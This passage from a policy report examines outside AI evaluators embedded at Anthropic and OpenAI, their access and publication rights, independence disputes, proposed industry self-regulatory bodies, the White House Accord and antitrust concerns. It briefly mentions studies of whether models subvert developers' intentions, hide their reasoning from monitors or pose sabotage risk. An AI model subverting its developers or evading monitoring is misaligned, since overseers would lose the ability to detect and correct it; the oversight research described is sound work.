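Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it will generally try to share such details when a question requires them. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on risk. The six may not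 share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

The fear of leaks has some basis. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing the missing text. METR did something similar in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and judged the redactions by their scope, their stated reasons, how they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and how much the missing material mattered. If METR objects publicly, readers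 learn that a redaction was too broad, but they still can't see the evidence.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. METR has the highest, and other evaluators get less. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship. That may be true, but Anthropic also said it would reconsider SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable now.

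The company compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can neither choose its examiners nor dismiss them. Before the terms were public, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The October terms give METR more freedom to publish but do not change this.

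### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the announcement. Each organisation has its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
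- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far with reinforcement learning. A broader assessment of the company's monitoring depends on further agreement about its scope.
- Transluce, another nonprofit, spends six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027.
- Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the internal workings of models, helps to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

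These terms fall well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expected the relationships to deepen. It acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment. Mowshowitz adds that nobody is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first job Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators.

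A narrow scope has advantages. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. Apollo may well answer four precise questions more firmly than a general visitor could answer a vague one, but the developer has to agree to the questions.

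According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to OpenAI's intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours. But if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks, and the claim was neither verified nor confirmed, a regulator reading Apollo's report would learn that something was missing but not that the system had been off.

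| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | METR takes no payment from AI companies but uses free access and computing credits | The same for METR; OpenAI provides Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Agreed questions, models and periods |
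| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo talks to approved staff; nobody has access to Slack |
| Right to publish | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thought its assignment looked much like contract work. Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should not count it as an independent check, as it might count Apollo or METR.

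### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

In May 2026, well before the October agreement, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence that was not public, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

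In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By then METR was starting an 11-week study based on the company's internal data and interviews with staff. On 5 November it published the results and a review of the August report, in which it said that Anthropic had understated the speedup.

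METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR used Anthropic's own data to contradict the company on a central question about risk, and Anthropic did not stop it from doing so. A government relying on Anthropic's August report would have had too low an estimate.

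Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study, but METR could say whether Anthropic had used that right and how far the findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It concluded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. For example, METR reported that it had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

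The August and November figures show how much this matters. They look contradictory, but Anthropic was comparing its research with and without AI, while METR was comparing recent progress with progress before October 2025. Suppose AI was responsible for 60% of the extra speed that METR measured (the share is invented, since METR said only that it was a majority). Progress would then have run at 1.36 times its old pace without the additional help from AI:

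1.9 − (0.6 × 0.9) = 1.36

The additional help would have made progress 1.9 ÷ 1.36, or about 1.4, times as fast. That is less than a doubling, which fits what Anthropic wrote in August. But AI was already helping before October 2025, so its full contribution is larger, by an amount that can't be calculated from these figures. Readers have only METR's word that Anthropic's estimate was too low, since they can't do the calculation themselves.

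Some of the public evidence is of the kind METR had distrusted in May. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had access to better evidence, but outsiders can read little beyond the polls.

Anthropic's McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the study was separate from the October agreement and began earlier. The new agreement replaces the general right to redact with a right to redact only narrow categories of information. How much more METR can publish depends on those categories, because Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and the redacted evidence may well have included both.

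The findings also bore on a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy for dramatic acceleration in AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had not worked on the study, thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR could supply evidence and publish an opinion, but Anthropic wrote the threshold and decided when it applied.

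### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a longer statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that their investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything the three had described. They said that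 OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and they promised to continue working with outside assessors.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He said talking to METR was his job, and believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had removed sensitive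 details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the additional breach was and the researchers have an interest in having their version believed. If the researchers did pass on trade secrets that METR did not need, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act.

The three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. This could happen whichever account is true. An engineer who knew exactly which rule the three had broken could avoid breaking it and keep talking to evaluators, but one who knows only that the dismissals involved METR is safest saying as little as possible to METR. She may leave out a small worry that an evaluator would have recognised as important.

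The agreements that OpenAI signed in November make the rules clearer, but they also restrict contact with staff. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An unapproved engineer who thinks her manager has hidden a failed test would therefore have to let the company know she wants to talk. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid this problem.

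### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

In September, Amodei named METR as the kind of organisation that should have a permanent place inside developers. David Sacks responded by telling the industry to stop pretending that METR was independent "when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The columnist Erick Erickson extended this criticism in Townhall, arguing that people who own shares in Anthropic also fund the movement to regulate AI, and that a future agency would take its advisers from nonprofits with the same donors. He traced money from Anthropic investors to advocacy groups but not to METR, and disclosed that Anthropic's own Claude had written nearly all of the column.

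Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a more specific claim by another writer, Kevin Bass. He alleged that the wealth Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, holds in Anthropic shares helps to fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and that they in turn support METR. Moskovitz has put the shares into his foundation. Forbes estimated the holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz said that he gained nothing personally from the shares, and the head of Coefficient Giving said that they had not gone to his organisation. Protos did not verify the claim, and the latest tax filing for Good Ventures does not mention Anthropic by name.

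METR is funded by donations and announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. It says it accepts no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* names the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's funders, and adds that others are connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement to which Moskovitz also belongs. METR's rule would exclude a payment from Anthropic but not, as El Destape describes it, a gift from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. Bass has therefore identified a gap in the rule but has not proved whether any money has passed through it, or how much.

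The personal ties are much better documented, because METR has disclosed them. It says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff came from Anthropic. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Sacks is therefore right about staff, but his claim about investors remains unproven.

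SE Gyges fears that METR will be too soft on Anthropic, while Sacks fears that it will help Anthropic obtain rules that hurt its competitors. METR's May and November reviews are good evidence against the first concern, because METR publicly told Anthropic that one risk report was poorly supported and that another understated the acceleration of AI research. The reviews are little evidence against the second. The finding that AI research is speeding up embarrassed Anthropic over its August report, but it also supports Amodei's argument that the whole industry should slow down, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

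A better test of Sacks's charge is whether METR also publishes results that weaken the case for slowing down. It has done so at least once, in a 2025 study that found experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

### Bias without payment

METR is unusually frank about how access affects its judgement. In a footnote to the Hugging Face investigation, its researchers wrote that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this had influenced some of their decisions while drafting, editing and redacting, but they stood by their conclusions.

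Suppose an evaluator wants only to inform the public and expects to carry out ten more assessments at a company. It believes that publishing one harsh paragraph would raise the risk of losing all access by 10 percentage points. If it published the paragraph, it would lose an average of one future assessment (0.1 × 10). The evaluator would therefore inform the public better by softening the paragraph, unless the public would gain more from it than from a whole assessment. This incentive exists even though nobody has offered the evaluator anything. A contractual right to publish does not remove it, because the developer does not need to block the paragraph. The incentive weakens as access becomes harder for the developer to withdraw.

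Free computing works in a similar way. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits. It could not have analysed so many transcripts in the time available without them. The credits covered research costs and did not enrich anyone at METR, but they came from the company under investigation. An evaluator that could not get such credits would have to raise the money elsewhere or do less work.

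Evaluators who sit among a developer's staff also get to know them. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who join the Friday drinks find it harder to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo insisted that auditors need access to people above all. METR's researchers at OpenAI needed staff to answer their questions and collect more data, so keeping evaluators at a distance to limit friendships with staff would also leave them less well informed.

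Shared training causes a subtler problem. People who learned their trade in the same few laboratories are likely to trust the same tests and overlook the same dangers, even when they are honest. A second evaluator from the same circle would therefore add little. Anthropic requires its evaluators to have deep expertise, own no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Few people outside these circles have that expertise.

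Hiring evaluators from other backgrounds is one way to avoid social ties, but it can replace them with commercial ones. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty's staff may have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's do, but Accenture has far more money at stake in the relationship.

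Finally, the developer's choice of evaluator can slant the evidence even if every evaluator reports honestly. Suppose five honest, competent evaluators would put the chance of a serious failure in the same model at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A developer that knows their views can invite the one with the lowest estimate. The regulator then reads a report that puts the risk at 1%, when the average of the five is 3%. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know which evaluators the developer turned down.

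## Private bodies that write or enforce frontier AI standards

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one. If all developers answered to one private body with a common rulebook, no single company could do this, but together they might control the body. A self-regulatory organisation is a body of this kind, funded by an industry to write and enforce rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. In a regulatory market, the government instead licenses several competing private regulators, and each developer hires one of them.

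### From an industry forum to a planned authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety research and good practice. Every major frontier lab except xAI now belongs to it, according to Lawfare. The Forum publishes guidance and helps members share information about threats, but it cannot stop a member from releasing a model.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and is now its chair, proposed a much stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision and is funded by them. The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. Any developer whose model crossed the threshold would share new models up to 30 days before release. The body would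 then work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

Developers would help design the early tests, so they could train their models to pass them. Hassabis recognised this problem and wanted the body to eventually write its own secret tests. Until it did, a pass would be weak evidence that a model was safe.

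The heads of the other two leading developers had different institutions in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. OpenAI's Sam Altman looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example.

The White House was already considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In early August, officials met the largest AI companies to discuss how to regulate frontier models. Smaller developers complained that officials were working out the rules in private with their biggest competitors, according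 to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

The plan then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

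On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch a body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up.

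The candidates for scientific adviser reportedly included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Some candidates had not yet been approached. If Barnes accepted while still running METR, she would be advising a body that decides whether to certify auditors, including METR and its competitors.

A few unreliable websites have since reported that the authority has launched, but no established news outlet had confirmed this by early December 2026. OpenAI has confirmed only that the companies are working together. The authority's name, timetable and functions come from unnamed people, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has said what enforcement powers the authority would have. The Frontier Model Forum is therefore the only one of these bodies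 known to exist.

### How the SEC supervises FINRA

Most American firms that sell securities to the public have to join FINRA. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises this work. FINRA must submit new rules to the SEC, which invites public comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules, and a firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

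The Cato Institute (2026) recounts that Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975, after experience had shown gaps between what the self-regulators did and what regulation required. The courts have also limited FINRA's powers. In a case brought by the firm Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

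Without such a supervisor, nobody outside the industry can reject a weak rule. Suppose a safeguard would cost each of three developers $100 million and prevent an expected $1 billion of harm to the public. The developers together expect to pay for only $150 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. They would be spending $300 million to save $150 million, so they vote against the safeguard, even though the public would gain far more than it costs. An agency with the SEC's powers could add the safeguard to the rulebook, but the planned AI authority would have no such agency above it.

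A developer could also leave a voluntary authority and lose only the authority's endorsement, whereas a brokerage firm that leaves FINRA generally loses the right to deal with the public. The authority would therefore have good reason not to offend its largest members.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises a private regulator for horse racing. Both arrangements rest on acts of Congress, so Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) is too narrow in reporting that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Congress has passed no such act for AI, and an executive order would probably not have been enough to force developers to join a self-regulatory organisation.

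A private regulator might face constitutional challenges even if Congress authorized it. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation in Washington, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law without properly appointed officers. The horse-racing regulator has faced similar lawsuits. A purely voluntary body largely avoids this objection because it has no government power, but for the same reason it cannot force anyone to comply.

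The supervisor would also need to understand AI, the way the SEC's staff understand securities markets. An agency that could not assess a proposed test would have to rely on the self-regulator's explanation of it. Agrell and Gautier's model of soft capture would then apply to the supervisor, which would pass on the industry body's analysis instead of a company's. Lawfare suggests building the supervisor around the part of CAISI that evaluates models before release, and keeping it in the Commerce Department but separate from NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate. It warns that any such agency will follow the party in power, wherever it is placed in the government.

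### Who pays and who sits on the board

Supporters of self-regulation point first to money and speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that member fees could pay for evaluators and testing equipment without waiting for Congress to approve an annual budget, and that an industry body could update its benchmarks as the technology changes. Hassabis suggested revising the tests every three months or so, which would be very fast for a federal rule. The developers also employ many of the people who know how to test these models. Dessein's case for delegation supports this argument if the developers have nearly the same goals as the public.

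Industry money is also the main objection. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares it to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings. FINRA addresses this by giving representatives of the public more board seats than industry representatives. The article reports a continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests shift until the board no longer puts the public first.

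A narrow majority is especially vulnerable to this. On a board with six public members and five from industry, a single public member who hopes to work for a developer could give the industry a majority. The industry may also be able to influence the board through funding, without a majority. If three companies each pay a third of the budget, one of them can threaten to stop paying after an unwelcome finding, and the board then has to choose between softening the finding and dismissing staff.

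Nguyen and colleagues therefore want to fund three tasks separately instead of relying on the board to control all of them. No money from AI companies would go to writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations, for example the research organisation RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Developers would commit to several years of funding and access, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Public interest groups and allied governments would have reserved seats.

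This plan addresses the threat to withdraw funding better than extra board seats do, but it leaves open who would pay for the specifications. Congress could, but that would bring back the slow budget process that an industry-funded body is supposed to avoid. Foundations could too, although the dispute over METR's donors shows how hard it is to find large AI safety gifts that nobody can connect to an AI company.

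Nguyen and colleagues also recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring continuously, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. But a company can follow every required procedure and still release a dangerous product, which is the weakness critics see in Europe's first AI Act standard. A body that certified processes would also need results from real tests to know whether the processes worked.

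### Licensed private regulators

A regulatory market is meant to combine private expertise with public goals. The law professor Gillian Hadfield developed the idea for AI with Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when they first proposed it and later co-founded Anthropic. The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a given kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that can show they have a way to achieve it. Each developer must buy a licensed regulator's services and follow its rules. The regulators choose their own methods and compete for clients on price and quality.

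Competition alone would reward the regulator that asked least of its clients. Licensing is supposed to prevent this, because the government checks whether each regulator's clients achieve the required outcome and withdraws the regulator's licence if they do not. In the dispute over Anthropic's draft bill, Charlie Bullock expected the same problem with unlicensed auditors, who he thought would compete by being undemanding.

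The check works well for common accidents but poorly for catastrophes. Suppose two regulators have four clients each. With the good regulator, each client has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and with the bad one the chance is 5%. The chance that a whole year passes without a catastrophe is

0.99⁴ ≈ 96% for the good regulator's clients

0.95⁴ ≈ 81% for the bad regulator's clients

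In most years both regulators would have a perfect record, so the government could not rely on outcomes to decide which one should lose its licence. It would have to study near misses, repeat some of the regulators' tests and inspect their clients itself, which would require much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

The policy writer Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it every year. In return, the developer would not be liable when other people misused its models to cause harm, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its standards, and the government could withdraw the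 licence of a body that ignored such breaches. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a similar system of "independent verification organisations". It backed a California bill, SB 813, that would have let the state's attorney general designate such bodies and given the developers they certified some protection in court. The bill stalled in 2025.

This protection gives developers a strong reason to join but removes a reason to be careful. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that criminals will use a model to cause $500 million of damage. A developer liable for all of it would expect to pay an average of $10 million a year. It would buy a $4 million safeguard that halves the risk, because the safeguard would save it $5 million. With the protection, the safeguard would save it nothing, so it would buy it only if its private regulator required it. The private standard then replaces liability law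 as the reason to take precautions, and a weak standard does more damage than it would if victims could still sue.

Supporters can fairly reply that courts act only after harm has occurred, that judges often know little about AI, and that victims may never be fully compensated. These are reasons to use licensed bodies alongside lawsuits. A licensed body could check developers who can still be sued, though a voluntary system would then need another way to attract them.

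The following table compares these designs with the White House Accord, an agreement that six companies signed in September 2026.

| | Sets the goals | Chooses the methods | Pays | Can remove the body or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Congress and the SEC | FINRA, with SEC approval | Member firms | The government |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported | Its founding companies | The authority | Not announced, presumably its members | Nobody outside the industry, as far as is known |
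| Regulatory market | Government | Licensed private regulators | Developers, as clients | The government, by withdrawing a licence |
| White House Accord | The companies, within broad aims agreed with the president | The companies and their auditors | The companies | The company that hired the auditor |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and deployment, mainly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board would receive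 both sets of reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the Accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

On 3 December administration officials met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the details:

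- by 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will put its internal controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, the companies have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

Under the Accord, the companies write the standards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* quotes their promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. The White House statement doesn't make clear whether the "minimum internal standards" will be one shared text or six separate ones.

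Suppose one company has staff review 20% of the actions its AI agents take on outside computer systems, while another reviews 1%. Both controls may work as designed, so both companies could get a clean audit report. An official who read the two reports would learn that each company did what it had planned, but not which plan was adequate. The deadlines make this more likely, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could still point out that a control was too weak if its contract allowed it to comment on more than whether the control worked.

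A shared text might not be much stricter. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders reportedly helped stop the plan for a federally supervised regulator. If the six decide by consensus, either company could hold out for a weaker rule. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might agree on more among themselves, which is one argument for their separate authority.

Voluntary standards can also take the place of law. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders told an AI safety event in September that the world needs "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem. The White House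 asked the companies to agree among themselves first and put off its own decision while they talked, which fits this worry.

It is too early to say that the Accord has displaced government regulation. Its text says that it may make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations later, and members of Congress have continued to write bills. FINRA's history also shows that Congress can strengthen public control over a private regulator, although the 1975 reform came about four decades after the laws that set up the system in the 1930s. If Congress writes the Accord into law, it will probably start from the standards that six companies agreed on in early 2027.

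### Safety cooperation and antitrust law

Competitors that write common rules can also use them to restrict competition. In September Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, CNA reports, said the real argument is about who drafts the rules, who has a say and who benefits. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has his own interest in who writes the rules, but it is fair to raise his objection about a body that three large developers are founding.

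Fixed testing costs are hardest on small companies, as critics of mandatory audits have pointed out. If the tests cost $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, and 10% for one that takes in $200 million. The founders could therefore burden several small rivals by slightly lowering the threshold for a frontier model. They could give a plausible safety reason, and they might be right, since a smaller model may be dangerous. According to 李, the first round of evaluations is not expected to cover Meta or most developers of open models. This would spare them the cost at first, but some people in the industry fear that developers of open models would struggle to help write rules that may later apply to them. Hassabis's plan to reserve board seats for these developers would make it easier for them to take part.

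Developers have asked for protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any laboratory that has a specific concern.

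The officials have strong legal support when companies share technical warnings. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. If one developer tells the others how criminals got past its safeguards, they can all fix the same weakness and still compete on price and quality. An agreement to delay new models by 60 days is much harder to defend, because it limits what customers can buy. The 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

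Hassabis wanted his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. This might be its most valuable power in an emergency, but it is also the power that would make the body most like a cartel. Someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. If a federal agency supervised the body, the agency could judge whether the danger justified a delay and order it publicly, whereas a private authority would be asking competitors to make that judgement about their own products.

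The Center for AI Safety suggests that the Accord's clause on regular meetings could work as the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked for, and might then be the most important part of the document. The clause may well discourage federal officials from bringing a case over such meetings. But it does not change the antitrust statutes, so customers or competitors who think the companies have broken them can still sue.

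## What other industries show about auditors and delegated inspectors

AI evaluators are too new for anyone to have measured how their reports depend on who chooses and pays them. Other industries have relied on company-paid auditors and inspectors for decades, and economists and official investigators have studied the results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a regulator let researchers change the rules for randomly chosen auditors and compare them with the rest.

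### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and wrote a report. The safeguards looked strict. Teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

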